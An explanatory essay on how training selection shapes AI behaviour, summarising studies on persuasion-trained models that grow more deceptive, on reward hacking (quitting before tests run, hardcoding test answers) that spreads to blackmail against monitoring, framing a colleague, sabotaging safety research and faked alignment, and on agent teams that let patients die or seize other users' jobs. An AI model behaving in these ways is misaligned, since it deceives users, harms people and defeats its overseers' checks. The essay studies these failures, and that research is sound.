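Rejection fine-tuning, a simple training method, meets Lewontin's three conditions almost literally. The model writes several answers to one request (variation), a judge picks the best and the developer discards the rest (unequal survival), and the model trains on the winners, so it writes more like them (transmission). Suppose 10% of a model's sales pitches contain an invented claim, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. If the developer draws pitches in pairs and trains on the winners,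 and the resulting model reproduces their mix, the share with invented claims rises to 12% after one round and 43% after ten, even if the judge never notices the inventions.

Reinforcement learning works on the same principle, but it calculates which adjustments would make high-scoring answers more likely instead of relying on chance to produce better variants. In both methods, all of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights, so rewarding one behaviour can change others that nobody scored. Animal breeders face a similar problem, because selecting for one trait often changes others.

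Objectives, filters and incentives have rough counterparts in AI training. The reward is the objective. The choice of training data is a filter, because it determines which text the model can learn from. The training environment, meaning the tasks, instructions and automatic checks, sets the incentives. For example, if a program can pass a test by quitting before the test runs, the environment rewards quitting.

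### Rewarding whatever wins the audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models using an audience's approval as the reward. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by another model, compared two versions of each message. The researchers trained on the version that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

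The table shows the second method's results on products, candidates and articles that the models had not trained on. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

| Arena | Model | Win rate after training | Share of messages with a problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
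| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging harm: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging harm: 1.0% to 1.4% |

The problems grew in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Real people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons.

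The headline figures make the trade-off look more consistent than it was. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The election figures combine results from different models. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, while Llama won more readers and produced less disinformation.

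It is also unclear how much of the harm came from selection. With the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, but its win rate barely changed, reaching 50.1%. If invented claims hardly helped the model win, the audience cannot have selected strongly for them, and some of the increase may be a side effect that any further training would produce. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would distinguish between the two explanations.

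### Cheating on tests and what comes with it

Reward hacking in coding is easier to detect, because a program either solves the problem or tricks the test. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned such tricks in training also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims, none of which the training had rewarded. The most reliable remedy the team tried was to reword the training instructions to present the tricks as acceptable.

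In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising each test and returning the answer that test required. The instructions mentioned these tricks. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

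The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. In another, it could gain more influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in training runs where they never learned to.

Closing the loopholes kept misbehaviour low because the models could no longer gain anything by cheating. Rewording the instructions also kept other misbehaviour low, although the models still cheated. One version told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was aligned behaviour in this case. Models trained this way scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

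The usual explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions gets rewarded for disobedience, while a model with permission to cheat gets rewarded for following its instructions. The reward selects the same cheating in both cases, but the instructions affect what else the model learns. Researchers call giving the model this permission "inoculation prompting".

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate, but its stated opinion was a poor predictor of how later training would affect it. Once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with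 0.25 to 0.36.

Other attempts to teach open models to cheat have produced weak or inconsistent side effects, and sometimes none. Jose and Stastny cite a replication in which rewording the instructions brought no measurable benefit. Nobody can yet predict which combinations of model and environment are dangerous.

Rewording can also hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembled the training instructions, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar flaw. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 22% when the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format.

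These experiments mostly trained models to imitate fixed examples, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misbehaviour when they made training more like reinforcement learning, but it did not disappear. This matters in practice because, they report, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

Developers can compare candidate wordings without a full training run because, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), instructions that draw out more bad behaviour before training tend to leave less of it after training. Anthropic found that longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

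### Choosing what a model reads

Before developers reward a model for completing tasks, it learns from a vast collection of text in a stage called pretraining. Developers can filter that text to keep the model from learning things they don't want it to know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining data. The filtering did not harm the models' unrelated abilities.

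They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining did. But the filter did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool.

A more precise filter can remove individual words or word fragments and leave the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this gave a better trade-off than removing whole documents and became more effective as models grew. No model tested had more than about 7 billion parameters.

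A disposition is harder to filter out than a body of knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about misbehaving AI systems. They removed most discussion of AI from the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then asked it to choose between good and bad actions in thousands of scenarios. It chose the bad action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered text.

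Adding good examples worked much better. When about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well, the rate fell to 9%. After this model and the unfiltered one had the same safety training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. In selection terms, the documents supplied good variants for later training to build on, whereas the filter only removed some bad ones.

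Results on larger models have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to o4-mini, adding them between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Documents about well-behaved AI still helped on questions close to their content, though less than before. In more realistic conversations, they had similar effects to documents about badly behaved AI. On agent tasks, where the model took a series of actions with tools, neither kind made a clear difference. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so the result does not show how well the documents would work alongside it.

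Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed how easily later training can override such documents. They taught a model of roughly 110 billion parameters about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit gave the same answer. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the training decisions (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally when asked about it in conversation.

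Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing their behaviour specification and report substantially less misbehaviour in agent tasks. Documents that explain a rule may work better than fictional stories, particularly if later training demonstrates the same rule. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the model fully learned the charter rules that training demonstrated, but followed two undemonstrated rules only 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents.

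These larger tests cast doubt on shaping a model's character through the documents it is trained on. They do not contradict the finding that filtering can keep specific knowledge out of a model, because they added documents and did not filter any out.

### Well-behaved agents in careless teams

A developer can also change the rules a model works under without changing its weights. The following experiments did not train the agents or select among them, so they measure how rules affect behaviour before any adaptation.

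Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. One task was to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide how far to exceed the cost limit or miss the 95% target and let more patients die.

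Teams of agents sacrificed more lives than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models, at 3 percentage points. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from how its members behave alone or from how the team did on another task.

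Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main cause in the sepsis task. Programmers kept to their own parts, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software or to fix a problem once they found it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap in the news task.

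Several obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close it either.

The most reliable remedy combined a safety specification, which the manager wrote for everyone, with a safety lead, a programmer who had authority to change any file. Either one alone gave uneven results. The lead restored testing and repair, while the specification seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. A similar combination worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so other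 companies' agents may respond differently.

### Agents that work for different people

Those teams shared one goal, but agents increasingly deal with other people's agents over a shared budget, calendar or booking. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent coordinating for all users with a group in which each user had their own agent. The groups did worse in all four settings, even when the agents could message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

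| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for releasing code | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | A known priority order |
| Clinic calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled properly | 71% | Stricter booking instructions (95%) |
| Group orders and travel bookings | Met a user's special request about twice as often | – | A check before payment |

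Conflict was not the only problem, because with the computing budget many agents did nothing. When groups of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Having a lead helped because the lead was responsible for setting priorities.

In group orders, agents often paid before reading a message about another user's needs, such as having to eat early because of medication. Letting only a lead check out did about as well as rerunning the failed attempts unchanged. A rule in the booking software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages worked better. With this rule, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed attempts met the request, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. Written house rules against checking out early also helped, but the groups still did much worse than the coordinator. Unlike the house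 rules, the block was a filter, so it worked however an agent interpreted its instructions.

### Market rules and penalties

Markets often solve such problems by giving participants different signals. Suppose ten agents choose between two services with five places each. If they all follow the same coin toss, they pick the same service and only five get a place. If each tosses its own coin, about 8.8 get a place on average, although each agent still picks each service half the time. A rota that assigns five agents to each service would give all ten a place.

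*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups of nine agents left capacity unused in all five models tested. Giving each agent in a group a different number to consider, rather than giving all nine the same one, reduced the loss. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate either way, so the improvement came from spreading their choices within each group.

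Penalties for AI agents have been tested less in realistic work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research by Christoffersen and others in which formal contracts eased conflicts between individual and shared interests among agents trained by reinforcement learning. Paliskara and colleagues mention CoopEval, a benchmark for mechanisms that sustain cooperation, but note that studies of this kind measure payoffs in games, not results for users.

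In their own experiment with the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without them. Training agents to maximise the group's total would therefore risk selecting for takeovers, unless the developer penalised takeovers or let only a job's owner stop it.

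A fine also needs a way to affect later behaviour. People remember fines, but an agent whose weights stay fixed between tasks will repeat the offence unless it keeps notes, its user switches to another agent, or its developer uses its record of fines in training. The guarantees about paying no-regret learners assume that participants adjust to what they earn, which many deployed agents may not do.

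### More control than over people, and less

In some respects, an AI developer has control that other designers lack. It sets the reward, the data and the environment together, whereas a research funder has to work against incentives that hiring committees set. It can also read what each agent did, and rerun a failure with one rule changed and agents that have no memory of the first attempt. Nobody can do that with people posting on a social network. Agents may also accept an assigned role more readily than people do. In the clinic, new instructions alone made groups of separate agents outperform the coordinator.

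But the developer has less insight into what it has selected. Baines and colleagues' two models gave similar answers about the charter and then made different decisions, so asking a model about its principles is a weak test. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed standard tests but failed when the format changed. People can also hide things from those who design rules for them, but the designers have a lifetime's experience of how people behave in new situations. The developer has to find out how a new model behaves in them, and a small fraction of conflicting examples may be enough to change that behavior.

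Developers also lose some control over a model once they release it. Anyone can retrain an open model, and competition between developers rewards systems that win customers. When agents from many companies share a calendar or a code repository, there may be no one with the authority to appoint a lead or rewrite every agent's instructions. Whoever runs the shared software can still impose a check, like the one before payment, that applies to every agent regardless of who trained it.
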